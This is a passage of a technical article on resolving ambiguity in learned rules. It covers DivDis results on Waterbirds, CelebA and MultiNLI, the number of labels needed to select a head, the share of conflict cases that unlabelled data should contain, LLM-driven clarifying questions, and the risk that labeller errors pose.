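| CelebA-CC-1 | Open mouth | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC-2 | "Attractive" | Smile | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC-3 | Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC-4 | Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
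| MultiNLI-CC | Relation between sentences | Negation | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did much better than ordinary training on five of the six tasks and slightly worse on wavy hair. Training two networks separately and using labels to choose the better one reached only 36.0% on Waterbirds-CC, so training for disagreement was essential. Without it, both networks presumably learned much the same rule, so choosing between them could not help.

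Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with last-layer retraining, giving each method the same number of additional labels, from 4 to 128. DivDis with 4 labels beat both last-layer retraining with 128 and ordinary training with 128 added conflict cases.

This is a large difference, but the two methods had different information even though they used the same number of labels. DivDis also used the 1,199 unlabelled validation images in Waterbirds, half of which are conflict cases. Last-layer retraining didn't use those images, but it needed a group-balanced set, which somebody has to assemble.

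Choosing a head at random from the labels' point of view, by labelling any unlabelled examples instead of those in dispute, takes more labels. Lee and colleagues show that if the best head's error rate is lower than the next best's by $\Delta$, then

$$m = \frac{2\,(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels suffice to choose the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For two heads with error rates of 10% and 50%, and a 95% chance of choosing correctly, that is 55 labels. On images that combined a handwritten digit with a car or truck, one label was enough when it came from an example in dispute, while random labelling took 32.

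Sometimes no further labels are needed. On the same images, heat maps showed that one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, so a person who knew the intended concept could choose between them by looking at the maps. This works only when the two features occupy different parts of the image.

### What the unlabelled examples must contain

DivDis can only separate two rules if the unlabelled examples include conflict cases, where the rules give different answers. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues varied the share of conflict cases in the digit-and-vehicle images in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023). DivDis worked best when half of the unlabelled images were conflict cases. Accuracy was up to 30 points lower with other mixtures, and it approached chance when there were no conflict cases.

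The loss explains why half is the best share. Suppose two rules each answer "yes" half the time and agree on a share $r$ of the unlabelled examples. The mutual information between them, in bits, is

$$1 + r\log_2 r + (1-r)\log_2(1-r).$$

For $r = 0.5$ this is zero, so one head can learn the bird and the other the background without penalty. For $r = 0.95$, as in the Waterbirds training set, it is 0.71 bits. The loss then penalises the pair of rules the method is supposed to find, and training may settle on another pair. Uncertainty sampling needs fewer conflict cases, since it worked on a pool with only 5% of them.

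More heads don't solve the problem. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement beyond two heads, and their results were up to 20 points worse with the second-best pretrained network than with the best. Lee and colleagues found four heads useful on images made of four smaller pictures, each of which predicted the label. But the best head for the hardest picture reached only 53.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 68.7% for training directly on that picture. Real data may contain many more than four features that fit the labels.

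If the pool contains no conflict cases, someone has to make them, as researchers did by pasting birds onto new backgrounds and coloured patches next to malignant lesions. To do this, they have to guess what the spurious feature is, and the editing can add a new spurious feature.

### Choosing questions for language models

A language model can write out some of the possible interpretations of a task, which makes it easier to look for cases that separate them. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use this to choose clarifying questions. The model generates a set of solutions that fit everything the user has specified so far, and several possible questions. It then works out how each solution would answer each question. If a share $p_k$ of the solutions give answer $k$, the value of the question is

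$$-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

With 20 candidate solutions, a yes-or-no question that splits them ten to ten gives 1 bit of information, and one that splits them nineteen to one gives 0.29 bits on average. The user answers the most informative question, the model discards the solutions that don't fit the answer, and the process repeats.

For programming tasks, the question can ask the user for the correct output on a particular input. The method runs all the candidate programs on several inputs and picks the input that best divides the programs by their outputs. This input is a conflict case for the candidate programs. On 48 programming tasks, four questions chosen this way led to more accurate programs than four questions the model wrote without comparing solutions. The method also worked better in a guessing game about animals.

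In the guessing game, Kobalczyk and colleagues also tried weighting each solution by the probability the model gave it. This worked considerably worse than counting all solutions equally, probably because when the model strongly favours one interpretation, questions that could rule out that interpretation look unnecessary. Uncertainty sampling is unreliable for the same reason.

The benefit was smaller for more capable models. The strongest one tested was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, so current models may gain less. The method also doesn't determine whether a task is ambiguous or when to stop asking, and it can't help if none of the generated solutions is the one the user wants.

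### Cases the labeller can't judge

Every method here relies on the labeller to label the chosen examples correctly. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a wrong label on a conflict case is much more harmful than one on an ordinary example. If someone mistakenly labels the blue square 0, that one label eliminates the shape rule and leaves the colour rule.

When the intended concept is truth, looking for labels that distinguish it from the labeller's beliefs can even make matters worse. If a labeller is right about 95% of claims, about 95% of a random sample of their labels will be correct. But truth and the labeller's beliefs conflict only on the claims the labeller gets wrong, so a method that finds only those claims will collect only incorrect labels.
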